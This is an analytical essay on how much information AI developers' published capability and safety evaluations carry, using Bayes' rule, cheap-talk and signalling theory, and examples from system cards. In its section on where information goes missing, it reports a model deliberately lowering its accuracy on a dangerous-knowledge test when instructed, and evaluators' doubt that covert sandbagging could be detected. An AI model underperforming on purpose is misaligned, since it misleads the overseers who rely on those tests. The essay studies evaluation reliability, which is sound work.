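# How much information published AI capability and safety evaluations carry

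## What AI developers publish, and what makes a result informative

Companies that train large AI models test them before release and publish part of what they find. Most of it appears in a system card, which some companies call a model card. This document comes out with the model and reports its capabilities, its safety tests and the reasoning behind the release. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, each published more than one system card in the autumn of 2026.

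The developer is the company that trains a model and publishes results about it. The reader is anyone outside the company who may act on those results, such as a buyer, user, investor, official, rival or researcher. Readers can rarely repeat the tests, and the developer has a product to sell. Readers therefore need to know whether a result is true and how much it should change their minds, given how the developer produced it and why the developer published it.

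### Scores, danger tests and ratings

A benchmark score is a model's result on a fixed set of tasks, usually the share it solved. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known security flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives the flawed code and the patch that repaired it, and must build a working attack. A grader records up to 16 stages of progress, from reaching the flawed code to running any program the attacker chooses. The model gets five attempts at each flaw, and one complete success earns full marks for that flaw.

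A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could seriously help someone cause harm. For biology, OpenAI gave Astra 322 questions, written by virologists and supplied by the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, about virus experiments that had gone wrong. An answer counts only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. Astra scored 55.78%, which would mean little without human results to compare it with. On the same test, 36 virologists averaged 22.1%, and OpenAI used 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, as its "indicative threshold". The score alone doesn't show whether Astra is dangerous, because OpenAI only hypothesizes that laboratory troubleshooting is one of the main obstacles for a novice who wants to make a weapon.

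A threshold rating is the developer's judgement that a model has or has not reached a named level of risk. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rulebook for severe risks, has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI self-improvement. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out a novel attack on a well-protected target given only a broad goal. Anthropic uses a different scale. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities, which concern known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2 capabilities, which concern novel ones.

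Test scores inform ratings but do not determine them. Astra beat the indicative threshold on three of OpenAI's four tests for High biological risk. OpenAI suspected that two of those three were saturated, meaning that strong models now score too well for the tests to distinguish between them, and it treated Astra as High as a precaution. The Critical rating in cybersecurity rested partly on expert-led trials. In one, Astra worked for 29 hours before it broke into a browser build that turned out to lack some standard protections, and then needed 12 more hours to break into the official release. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) separates the evaluations used to assess each threshold from "additional informational assessments", so a reader can at least see which results OpenAI used for the rating.

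### Who tests, who sets the bar, who decides what to print

The developer runs most of the tests, but outsiders ran some of Astra's. SecureBio tested it on biology, and Irregular, a security company, tested it on cyber attacks. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, solved 34. OpenAI summarizes both sets of findings in its card. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, gathered about 102,000 published results and found that only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark, though that party was not always the developer.

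The developer also sets the threshold for each test. The virology threshold comes from experts' scores, but for three new tests of Critical biological capability, OpenAI concedes that "setting an indicative threshold for this task is difficult" and uses provisional figures from internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Developers can also change their thresholds. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons.

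OpenAI writes an internal report on its safeguards, its internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation based on that report, and the company's leadership decides whether the model can launch. The card's safeguards section is a public summary of the report that leaves out details that might help an attacker. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the short version for the public, gives Astra's Critical rating in cybersecurity but omits its High rating in biology.

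### How far a result should move a reader

Informativeness is the extent to which a result should move a reader who knows how the developer produced it and why the developer published it. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the reader's odds on a claim before seeing the result, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the published result if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

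Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has some dangerous capability. Suppose also that developers give a High rating to 90% of models with the capability and 30% of models without it. Out of 100 models, 20 would have the capability, and 18 of those would get a High rating. Of the 80 without it, 24 would also get a High rating. A High rating therefore raises the probability that the model has the capability from 20% to 18/42, or about 43%, while a lower rating reduces it to 2/58, or about 3%. The likelihood ratio of a High rating is 90/30, or 3, which means that the rating triples the odds, from 1:4 to 3:4.

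Now suppose that developers also rate harmless models High 90% of the time. The ratio is then 1, and the reader who started at 20% stays at 20%. The High rating is correct for every dangerous model that gets it, but it is not evidence of danger, because harmless models get it just as often.

A result can also be accurate and carry little information because readers already expected it. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a claim after a result is at most its earlier probability divided by the probability the reader had given to that result. If a reader was 95% sure that the developer would announce a High rating, the announcement can raise a belief of 20% to at most 21.1% (0.20/0.95). The same limit applies to the opposite claim, which can rise from 80% to at most 84.2%, so the original belief cannot fall below 15.8%. These limits hold however good the test is. A lower rating might have changed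 the reader's beliefs much more, but the reader had given it only a 5% chance.

A surprising result can change a reader's beliefs far more than an expected one. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, spent five months building a simulated company network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A reader who had shared the institute's expectation and given this result a 10% chance could find some claims up to ten times as probable as before.

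Whether a result is surprising also depends on the question. When OpenAI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra was its first public release to reach High in AI self-improvement, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that he expected this level of capability, but he credited OpenAI for admitting it when it could have avoided doing so. The announcement slightly changed his view of how forthcoming OpenAI is, but hardly changed his view of what the model can do.

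### Senders, types and messages

The 90% and 30% figures in the example describe how developers behave, and a reader needs some basis for estimating them. Economists try to derive such figures from what each party stands to gain, using signalling models, which describe communication between parties with different information.

In such a model, a sender knows a fact, called its type, that the reader does not. Here the sender is the developer, and its type might be that its AI model is dangerous or that it is harmless. The sender picks a message, such as a High rating. The reader sees the message, revises their beliefs and acts. Because the reader's action matters to the sender, and the sender can foresee it, the sender may choose its message to influence that action.

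If every type sends the same message, the types are pooling. The likelihood ratio is 1, and the message carries no information about the type. If each type sends a different message, the types are separating, and the reader can work out the type for certain. Developers who rate dangerous models High 90% of the time and harmless ones 30% of the time fall between these two cases. If the developers of harmless models gain a reason to want a High rating, the 30% will rise towards 90%, and the rating will become less informative even though the test hasn't changed.

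Textbook theory assumes that a sender knows its own type, but an AI developer often has only a rough idea of what its model can do. Before Astra's launch, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities", and the plain reading is that it did not yet know. A rating can therefore mislead readers even when the developer wants to be candid.

### Where information goes missing

Information can be lost at four points between the model and the reader's decision: the measurement, the choice of what to publish, the wording of the claim, and the reader's use of the claim.

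OpenAI warned that Astra's perfect ExploitBench score may be too high, because the model may have seen old vulnerabilities in its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given but got in by using a different one, from 2024, that it recalled. OpenAI also built a version of the test from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that Astra succeeded in 31.5% of attempts on such recent flaws, compared with 53.5% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Memory may not explain the whole drop from 100%, since the older test gives full marks for one success in five attempts and partial marks for partial progress. Still, the 31.5% is a better guide to how the model would do against future flaws.

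The way an evaluation scores refusals can also determine whether a model falls above or below a threshold. On a 60-question test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63.33%, below OpenAI's threshold of 80%. Astra declined to answer many of the questions fully, so as a precaution OpenAI also reports the score with those questions counted as correct, which is 90%. The two figures imply 38 correct answers and 16 refusals. SecureBio excludes refused questions in its own tests, and that method would give 38 out of 44, or 86%, which is also above the threshold.

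Results also depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's best performance, and on the harness, the software that supplies the model's tools and memory and fixes its number of attempts. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound because a better set-up might have improved the model's performance. A model may also not do its best. When instructed to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, Astra lowered its accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%, and OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably detect a model doing this covertly. These experiments show that Astra can underperform when prompted to, but they aren't evidence that it held back on the tests used for its ratings.

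Developers choose which test results and details to publish, so an accurate measurement may never reach readers, or may reach them without the settings that produced it. This selection affects the likelihood ratio even when every published number is correct. If a developer would publish a good score but withhold a bad one, good scores make up a larger share of its published results than of all its results.

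A High rating that a developer gives "as a precaution" covers both dangerous models and models that the developer could not clear. Suppose a test flags 95% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones. If the rating simply follows the test, a High rating has a likelihood ratio of 4.75 and raises the reader's probability that the model is dangerous from 20% to 54%. If the developer, out of caution, also rates High half of the models that the test clears, 97.5% of dangerous models and 60% of harmless ones get a High rating. The ratio falls to about 1.6, and the reader's probability rises only to 29%. A rating below High is as informative as before, since it is still 16 times as probable for a harmless model as for a dangerous one, and it lowers the reader's probability to below 2%. Caution may well be the right policy for the developer, but it makes a High rating less informative.

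A developer can also change what a label means without changing the label. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a review on the forum LessWrong, objected that Anthropic had narrowed its threshold for novel weapons from a model that could "significantly help threat actors" to one that could "functionally substitute for scarce human expertise". According to the review, Anthropic's policy called this a revision, while its system card called it a clarification. The change matters for later ratings because one of Anthropic's reasons for keeping Claude Opus 5.5 below CB-2 is that the model's failures limit its ability to stand in for scarce experts. Readers also may not know how close a model came to a threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's decision to keep its November model, Claude Mythos 5.2, below CB-2, but asked what higher number would have triggered the threshold. Without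 an answer, it is hard to estimate even roughly how often Anthropic would give the same rating to a dangerous model and how often to a harmless one.

Readers can also misjudge what a result applies to. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 68 papers on evaluation reporting and found that technical vocabulary and inconsistent formats make it hard for readers to judge whether a result applies to their intended use. A common mistake is to treat a result about a model as a result about a product. For example, the AISI tested versions of OpenAI's models that lacked the public versions' guardrails against cyber attacks, so its result shows what the underlying model can do, not what any subscriber can do with the public version.

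Readers can also easily count the same evidence twice. Suppose the reader who went from 20% to 43% on seeing a High rating sees a newspaper report of that rating the next day. If the reader treats the article as fresh evidence and applies the ratio of 3 again, the odds rise to 9 to 4, or 69%, even though the article contains only information from the system card.

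## What shared incentives and shared interpretations do to unverified claims

Economists use the term cheap talk for a claim that the speaker gives up nothing by making and the listener cannot check. Much of the prose in a system card is cheap talk, such as the statement that a model's safeguards are adequate for release. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) argues that such claims can be credible but do not generally lead to good outcomes. Their value depends largely on what the speaker wants the listener to believe.

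"Shared incentives" can mean three things. All developers may want readers to reach the same favourable conclusion about their models, in which case their claims tend to become uninformative. A developer and its reader may both want the reader to know the truth, in which case unverified claims can be enough to inform the reader. Or both may benefit from a favourable rating whether or not it is true. Neither then has a reason to make the rating accurate, and any errors harm other people.

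### When every developer wants the same conclusion

Suppose that 30 of 100 models resist misuse well, 70 do not, and readers cannot test which is which. Every developer wants readers to think its model is one of the 30. If readers believed the sentence "our model resists misuse", all 100 developers would write it, because writing it takes no effort. A reader who saw the sentence would then still put the probability that the model resists misuse well at 30%. A lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare gives the everyday example of an employer who asks applicants whether they are good workers, and all of them say yes.

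The developers don't have to coordinate for this to happen, since each has the same reason to make the claim. Some developers with weak models may have scruples about making it, however. If only 28 of the 70 made the claim, a reader who saw it could raise the probability that the model is strong to 30/58, or 52%. How informative the claim is therefore depends on how many developers of weak models would hold back from making it. The honesty of developers with strong models doesn't make it more informative, because they would make the claim anyway.

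*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) proves a version of this result for networks of AI agents, which are programs that use AI models to carry out tasks and can pass tasks to one another. Providers list their agents' skills in a public directory, and a caller that needs a task done chooses from the listings without seeing how often each agent succeeds. The title refers to the economist George Akerlof's 1970 analysis of markets in which buyers cannot see quality.

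Suppose two listings led callers to expect different success rates. A provider with the less impressive listing could copy the better one for free and get more work, so the difference could not last. In equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing their own behaviour, callers therefore expect the average success rate from every provider.

Mittal's simulation uses agents that succeed either 92% or 55% of the time. If there are equal numbers of each, callers expect every agent to succeed 73.5% of the time. A provider that has paid to make its agent reliable earns no more than one that hasn't, so providers stop paying, and the average falls towards 55%. Providers of reliable agents may also leave if they can earn more elsewhere. In the simulation, the market collapsed within a few rounds. Mittal assumed all the success rates and didn't query any AI models, so the simulation illustrates the proof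 but doesn't measure any real market.

Mittal also derives when a credential, such as a pass on a real test, would restore the difference. If the reward for an agent equals the success rate that callers expect from it, passing off an unreliable agent as reliable raises the reward from 0.55 to 0.92, a gain of 0.37. The credential must therefore cost the provider of an unreliable agent more than 0.37 and the provider of a reliable agent at most 0.37.

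Some differences between published evaluations and these listings make pooling less likely. A listing on today's agent networks gives only a yes or no, while a system card gives scores and at least some of the conditions behind them. This is close to the remedy Mittal proposes, a listing with a success rate, the test and date behind it, the model version and an expiry date. Outsiders can also rerun some published tests, and a large developer risks its reputation if they get different results. Mittal concedes that rerunning tests exposes invented results but not a biased choice of tests, and that it is less effective when the test questions are private.

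Danger ratings also lack a safeguard that agent networks sometimes have, where a caller tests an agent on a task whose answer the caller already knows and drops the agent if it fails. A reader of a danger rating may wait years for an event that shows the rating was wrong, and may never see one. The direction of the incentive is also less certain, because no provider in Mittal's model wants its agent to look unreliable, but a developer may want its model to look powerful to buyers and harmless to officials. The pooling result therefore fits a bare claim of safety or quality much better than it fits a score on a public benchmark.

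### When a developer wants slightly more than the truth

Mittal's proof assumes that every provider wants to look as reliable as possible. Some developers may want customers to overrate their model only somewhat, because a customer who buys a model for work it cannot do will complain and perhaps leave. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that a sender can still convey some information when its interests partly conflict with the receiver's. In the paper's model, the sender divides the range of possible facts into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the truth.

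In the simplest version, a model's quality is a number q between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The developer knows q and the reader doesn't. The reader chooses how heavily to rely on the model, a number a that is also between 0 and 1, and would like a to equal q. The developer would like a to equal q + b, where b is its bias, which the reader knows. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between a and its own ideal:

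reader's loss = (a − q)²

developer's loss = (a − q − b)²

Suppose b = 0.1 and a model's quality is 0.5. If the reader took reports at face value, the developer would report 0.6. If the reader subtracted 0.1 from every report, the developer would report 0.7. A larger correction would lead the developer to inflate the report further, so no rule for reporting the exact number is stable.

A coarser rule is stable. Suppose the developer reports only "low" or "high", with a cut at some quality t. On hearing "low", the reader knows that q lies between 0 and t and chooses the midpoint, t/2. On hearing "high", the reader chooses (1 + t)/2. For the cut to hold, a developer whose model is exactly at t must be indifferent between the two, so its ideal, t + b, must lie halfway between them:

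t + b = (1 + 2t)/4, which gives t = 1/2 − 2b

With b = 0.1, the cut is at 0.3, and the reader chooses 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". A developer whose model has a quality of 0.25 would like the reader to choose 0.35. The reader's choice is 0.20 below that if the developer reports "low" and 0.30 above it if the developer reports "high", so the developer truthfully reports "low". It would prefer to exaggerate slightly, but the only exaggeration available is too large. A developer at 0.35 would like the reader to choose 0.45, which is closer to 0.65 than to 0.15, so it reports "high".

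A "high" report is still fairly weak evidence that a model is in the top half of the range. All models in the top half get one, but so do 40% of those in the bottom half. The likelihood ratio is therefore 2.5, which raises the probability that the model is in the top half from 50% to 71%. A "low" report shows that the model is not in the top half.

To find out how many different messages are possible, note that each interval must be longer than the one below it by 4b. The lengths of N intervals have to add up to 1, and the lowest interval can have a positive length only if

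2N(N − 1)b < 1

For b = 0.1, the left side is 0.4 with two messages and 1.2 with three, so two is the maximum. If b is 1/4 or more, even two messages are too many, so the developer can convey nothing. A developer that wants the highest possible reading regardless of the truth has a b of at least 1, far above 1/4.

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) calculates the intervals for several values of b. The table adds the values worked out here and shows how much of the reader's average squared error the messages remove, compared with no information.

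| Bias (b) | Most messages possible | Share of the reader's error removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | 100% |
| 0.01 | 7 | 96% |
| 0.04 | 4 | 84% |
| 0.08 | 3 | 68% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 63% |
| 0.12 | 2 | 58% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0% |

Nobody has measured b for an AI developer, so readers cannot use the table to decide how far to trust a particular system card. The table does show that talk can still be informative when the speaker has a known bias, although good news will be vaguer than bad news. When b is 0.01, for example, the lowest interval is 0.023 wide and the highest is 0.263 wide. A reader would therefore learn more precisely where a model stands from an admission of weakness than from a claim of strength.

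The bias doesn't benefit the developer on average, either. With b = 0.1, the reader chooses 0.15 for 30% of models and 0.65 for 70%, which averages 0.5, the same as the average quality. The developer's expected loss is about 0.041, compared with 0.01 if it always told the truth and the reader believed it. The developer would therefore prefer to commit to honesty before seeing the results, but a promise to be honest can't bind it because the promise is also cheap talk.

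Real senders often reveal more than the theory predicts. Hasani Balyani and colleagues had eight AI models play the sender in about 39,600 trials, giving each model the true number, the bias and the payoffs. With b = 0.12, the messages carried about 4.5 times as much information as the most informative equilibrium allows. The models mostly announced the true number plus the bias, so that 0.40 became 0.52, instead of using intervals. Anyone who knew the bias could subtract it, and the exaggeration gained the sender nothing. Telling the models to maximize their own payoff made almost no difference.

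The study also cites laboratory experiments in which people often revealed more than the theory predicts, so the theory may be too pessimistic about some developers. But the AI models in the study played only one round, and the "reader" was a statistical procedure fitted to their messages, so they had no chance to learn how to mislead it. Companies write system cards repeatedly, with advice from lawyers and marketing staff, and may behave more as the theory predicts.

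### When developer and reader both want the truth

A bias of zero means that the developer wants the reader to rely on the model exactly as much as its quality warrants. A developer and a hospital might come close to this when discussing which medical questions a model gets wrong, if both would be liable for its mistakes. With zero bias, the developer reports the model's quality q, the reader sets reliance a equal to q, and neither could do better by acting differently. The reader therefore learns q exactly, even if the claim takes no effort to make and cannot be checked.

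That outcome isn't guaranteed. If the reader ignores all messages and always chooses 0.5, the developer loses nothing by sending the same message every time, which would make the reader right to ignore it. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium, and one exists for every value of b, including zero. Neither side can do better by changing its behavior alone, although both would be better off if the developer reported the truth and the reader listened.

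Something similar could happen to the warnings in system cards. If readers assume the warnings are boilerplate and skip them, developers have little reason to write them carefully, and the warnings become boilerplate. A developer with useful bad news would then struggle to get it noticed, even by readers who wanted it.

There are theoretical reasons to expect people to avoid babbling. Sobel (2007), in lecture notes also titled *Cheap Talk*, uses a condition that rules out any equilibrium in which the sender with the lowest type would rather reveal its type. With b = 0.1, a developer whose model has zero quality wants the reader to choose 0.1. Under babbling the reader chooses 0.5, which is 0.4 too high. If the developer could convince the reader that the model was worthless, the reader would choose 0, which is only 0.1 too low, so babbling fails the condition. The two-message equilibrium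 passes because the reader chooses 0.15 for this model, which is only 0.05 too high.

Under a further technical assumption, Sobel shows that only the equilibrium with the largest number of distinct responses from the reader meets the condition. Intuitively, an admission of very poor quality is believable because only developers of other poor models would want a reader to believe it about their own. This argument is about which equilibrium is reasonable, and doesn't ensure that actual readers will pay attention.

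System cards mix cheap talk with claims that are risky to falsify. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with verifiable disclosure, in which a sender can withhold information but cannot lie. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) studies a similar mixture, in which senders combine cheap talk with messages that are costly to falsify. A developer risks nothing by declaring its commitment to safety, but a false score on a public test could embarrass it when somebody repeats the test. Readers should not give the two claims equal weight just because they appear in the same document.

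### When developer and reader both want a good rating

So far the reader has wanted to know the truth, even when the developer didn't. But a reader may instead gain from the rating itself. The clearest theory of this situation concerns credit ratings, which are agencies' assessments of how likely a bond's issuer is to repay. *Rating agencies in the face of regulation* (Opp, Opp and Harris, 2013) points out that these ratings inform investors but are also used by regulators to restrict what institutions such as banks may do. A summary of an early version (Harris, Opp and Opp, 2010) gives the example of capital requirements, which set how much of its own money a bank must hold against its investments. If a high rating reduces that amount, the bank gains from the rating whether or not the bond is sound.

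A much simpler example with invented numbers shows how this affects the agency. An agency can rate 100 bonds, 40 good and 60 bad. A buyer gains 10 from a good bond and loses 10 on a bad one. A perfect test costs the agency 4.2 per bond, and the agency can collect all the buyers' gains in fees. Regulation gives the buyer of any highly rated bond a further benefit. The agency can test every bond and rate only the good ones highly, or skip the tests and rate every bond highly.

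| Regulatory benefit per highly rated bond | Agency's profit if it tests | Agency's profit if it rates every bond highly | What the agency does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −20 | −200 | rates nothing |
| 2 | 60 | 0 | tests, and rates 40 bonds highly |
| 5 | 180 | 300 | rates all 100 highly |

With no regulatory benefit, testing isn't profitable for the agency, and buyers learn nothing from its ratings. With a benefit of 2, testing is profitable and the ratings are fully informative. Above 3, the agency earns more by giving every bond a high rating, so the ratings carry no information. Opp and colleagues reach the same general conclusions in their much fuller model. Regulation that rewards high ratings can make them more or less informative, but it always increases the number of highly rated bonds. If the reward is large enough, the agency inflates its ratings instead of gathering information.

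The buyers in this example know that only 40% of the highly rated bonds are good. They expect to lose 2 on an average bond, but they buy because the regulatory benefit of 5 more than makes up for it. People who take the rating at face value lose, such as depositors who believe that a bank full of highly rated bonds must be safe. The regulator also loses, because its rule no longer limits the risk it was meant to limit. All of this can happen even when the companies selling the bonds don't pay the agencies, though they often do.

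AI developers rate their own models, so a developer is in the position of both the bond seller and the rating agency. Several kinds of reader could be in the position of the bank. A company's purchasing department may need a document that puts a model below some level of risk before it can sign a contract. An investor who plans to sell soon gains from any favourable rating that later buyers will believe. An official under pressure to adopt AI quickly may want a justification more than a warning. Each might also want the truth, for instance because they would be blamed for an accident, and a theory of credit ratings is not enough to determine which motive is stronger.

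The best opportunity to settle this with evidence would be a new law or insurance contract that started to reward a particular rating on a known date. A rise in favourable ratings after that date would not be enough, because high ratings can also become more common when ratings become more informative, as in the example, where their number rises from 0 to 40. The theory would fit if independent tests showed no matching improvement in the models and readers covered by the law or contract paid more for the rating than exempt readers. It would fit even better if the covered readers kept relying on a developer after outsiders had shown its ratings to be wrong.

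If readers ran their own tests, or left a developer after a bad error, that would be evidence against the theory. A jump in sales or share price when a model came out would not be evidence for or against it, because the new product, rather than its rating, could have caused the jump.

### Why readers need a common meaning

Even an honest and careful developer conveys nothing if readers don't understand its labels. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) uses a coin toss to explain how signals acquire meaning. One person sees how the coin lands and sends one of two arbitrary signs to another person, who has to interpret it. Either sign can stand for heads, as long as both people use the same code. If each chose a code at random, the second person would be right half the time, no better than guessing. If they repeat the game and find out when they were wrong, they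 will normally settle on a common code.

Readers of danger ratings rarely find out when they were wrong, so they are slow to correct a misunderstanding. They can also misread a label because they don't know the alternatives. Rosenstock notes that the meaning of a signal depends partly on the messages the sender didn't send. A reader who doesn't know that OpenAI has a Critical level might take High to be its most serious rating, while one who has read the framework would correctly infer that OpenAI considered a higher level and didn't apply it.

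But readers who share a vocabulary can all understand a company's statement of principles the same way and still learn nothing from it about the company. Rosenstock argues that a company's explicit commitment to behave ethically cannot by itself signal ethical intent. It does so only if companies that make such commitments reliably behave better than those that don't.

### Ten commentators and one system card

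When readers share an interpretation, their agreement can look like additional evidence. In the earlier example, a reader who counted one newspaper report of a High rating as fresh evidence went from 43% to 69%. The error grows quickly with repetition. If ten commentators repeat the system card's conclusion, and a reader who started at 20% treats each as an independent source with a likelihood ratio of 3, the reader's odds increase by a factor of 59,049, from 1:4 to about 14,762:1, or a probability of 99.993%.

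The correct probability is still 43%, because each repetition has a likelihood ratio of 1 for a reader who already knows the card's contents. In the example, 24 of the 42 models with a High rating are harmless, so a reader who became almost certain each time would be wrong 57% of the time.

Commentators can add evidence by checking the rating. Suppose a careful reviewer would find a serious flaw in half of the mistaken High ratings and in none of the correct ones. The reviewer would then object to 12 of the 24 mistaken ratings. If the reviewer studied a rating and did not object, the probability of danger would rise to 18 out of 30, or 60%. If a reviewer instead found that the test behind a rating was too easy, so that the true likelihood ratio was 1.5 and not 3, the probability would be only 27%. Either review would be useful because it would give the reader information missing from the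 system card.

Ten such reviewers would provide much more evidence than one only if they looked for different flaws. If all ten used the same method and would have caught the same 12 mistakes, ten clean reviews would leave the probability at 60%. If each had a separate 50% chance of catching each mistake, ten clean reviews would raise it to 99.9%. Mittal argues that AI agents that share training data and prompts tend to fail on the same inputs, so a large majority can be wrong together. Reviewers who rely on the same AI model to summarize a system card could have the same problem.

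A reader can sort commentary by what each writer checked or knew beyond the system card. A new test of the model can add evidence even if it produces the same rating.

### When readers adopt the developer's definitions

The developer's own threshold is the obvious candidate for a shared definition of a rating such as "High". Using it lets readers compare one release with the next and notice when a developer departs from its own rules. If every reader defined "High" differently, it would be hard to tell whether they disagreed about a model or only about the word.

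Readers risk adopting the developer's definition as their own standard of what matters. Suppose 20 of 100 models could significantly help someone build a novel weapon, and 5 of those 20 could also replace a scarce expert. A developer narrows its threshold from significant help to replacing an expert, as a LessWrong review accused Anthropic of doing, and then applies the new threshold without error. It rates 95 models below the threshold, including 15 that could still give significant help.

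A reader who worries about significant help should lower its probability only slightly after seeing a rating below the new threshold, from 20% to 15/95, or about 16%. Under the old threshold, an equally accurate rating would have lowered it to zero. A reader who has adopted the new definition along with the rating may think the probability is zero, although the developer has answered a different question.

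Adopting the definition also makes the developer's mistakes harder to find. All 95 ratings would look correct under the developer's new threshold, even though 15 of the rated models would be dangerous under the old one. Ten commentators who adopted the new threshold would all agree with the developer, and rechecking the test results would not change their minds. A reader can avoid this by using the developer's definition to interpret the rating, and a definition chosen before seeing the rating to decide whether the model is dangerous.

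## Danger ratings as costly signals and as advertising

A developer that rates its model High or Critical may have to add safeguards, delay the release or limit who can use the model, all of which cost it money. Readers may therefore have more reason to believe the rating than a claim that costs nothing to make. But the rating can also persuade investors and customers that the model is unusually powerful, and a developer might willingly pay to create that impression even if it were false.

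### When a cost makes a claim believable

The economist Michael Spence worked out the basic condition in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In his main example, employers can't tell in advance which applicants will produce 1 unit of output and which will produce 2. Studying is harder for the less productive applicants, so a level of education y costs them y but costs the more productive applicants only y/2. Employers pay 2 to anyone whose education reaches some level y* and 1 to everyone else, so reaching y* raises any applicant's pay by 1.

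If y* is 1.5, a less productive applicant would have to pay 1.5 to gain 1 and doesn't bother, while a more productive applicant pays 0.75 to gain 1. Employers can then rely on the degree even if the course teaches nothing useful. The same is true for any y* between 1 and 2. Below 1 everyone studies, above 2 nobody does, and either way employers learn nothing. In general, a signal separates the types if

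cost to a truthful claimant < gain from being believed < cost to a false claimant

A high cost is therefore not enough to make a claim informative. If every developer faced the same cost and gain, either all of them would make the claim or none would.

Suppose, with invented figures in millions of dollars, that a High rating commits a developer to safeguards, delays and lost sales worth 80. If the model really is dangerous, the safeguards save the developer an expected 50 in losses from lawsuits and an emergency withdrawal, so its net cost is 30. A developer with a harmless model has no such losses to avoid, so its net cost is the full 80. If a reputation for having a powerful model brings in 50 of extra investment, the first developer would gain 20 by rating its model High and the second would lose 30. Readers can then believe a High rating, because only developers with dangerous models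 would gain by giving one.

If safeguards become cheaper, so that the whole package costs 40, the developer of the harmless model can gain 10 by claiming danger. Cheaper safeguards are good for safety, but they make the rating weaker evidence of danger. The rating is also weaker evidence if a developer already runs the safeguards on all its models, because one more High rating then adds almost nothing to its costs.

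Withholding a model can fail Spence's condition, because delay can cost more for a developer whose model really is powerful. If a powerful model would earn 100 a month and an ordinary one 20, a three-month delay costs the first developer 300 and the second only 60. If looking powerful is worth 150 to each, only the developer with the ordinary model gains by withholding. Deterring that bluff takes some further cost, such as the risk of exposure by outside testers. If the bluffer expected to lose another 100 through exposure, the bluff would cost 160, more than the 150 gained. The honest developer would still need another reason to give up 300, such as a wish to prevent harm or to avoid blame for it. Withholding can therefore be better evidence that a developer is cautious than that its model is powerful.

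### One rating, two audiences

Investors and regulators read the same system card, but an investor may take "dangerous" to mean "capable", while a regulator may take it as a reason to restrict the model. Rosenstock lists this among the problems of public signals, which can mean different things to different receivers. Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons analyzed this problem earlier in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989), comparing what a sender can credibly tell each audience in private with what it can credibly tell both in public.

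This example ignores the cost of safeguards and assumes that any developer gains 60 if investors think its model is dangerous. If officials think so too, their restrictions cost the developer 40 if the model really is dangerous and 90 if it is harmless. The difference could arise because customers who need a rare capability put up with identity checks, whereas customers of an ordinary model switch to a rival.

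Both developers would claim danger in a private meeting with investors and deny it in a private meeting with officials, so neither audience would learn anything. In public, the developer of the dangerous model gains 20 if everyone thinks its model is dangerous, while the developer of the harmless model would lose 30 from the same belief about its own. Both therefore prefer to tell the truth in public, even though talking is free and nobody can check what they say. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline, because each audience makes the developer honest with the other.

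A claim of danger is a credible signal only if the resulting restrictions hurt a developer that makes it falsely more than one that makes it truthfully. If the restrictions cost every developer 40, all would claim danger, and if they cost every developer 90, none would. If they cost a developer 90 when its model is dangerous and 40 when it isn't, each developer would want readers to mistake its model for the other kind, and readers could believe neither. Officials could create this situation by investigating each model and placing the heaviest restrictions on those they find dangerous. That may be sensible policy, but it removes a developer's reason to volunteer the information.

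An actual rating combines both kinds of cost. Suppose 20 of 100 models are dangerous, and net safeguard costs are again 30 for the developer of a dangerous model and 80 for the developer of a harmless one. Investors would reward a developer with 400 if they were certain its model was dangerous, and with proportionately less if they were unsure. Official restrictions also grow in proportion to officials' certainty, and in this example they cost both kinds of developer the same.

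| Cost of restrictions if officials are certain | Net gain if readers are certain | Models rated High | Probability that a High-rated model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | all 100 | 20% |
| 240 | 160 | 20 dangerous, 20 harmless | 50% |
| 300 | 100 | 20 dangerous, 5 harmless | 80% |
| 340 | 60 | 20 dangerous | 100% |
| 380 | 20 | none | no High ratings to judge |

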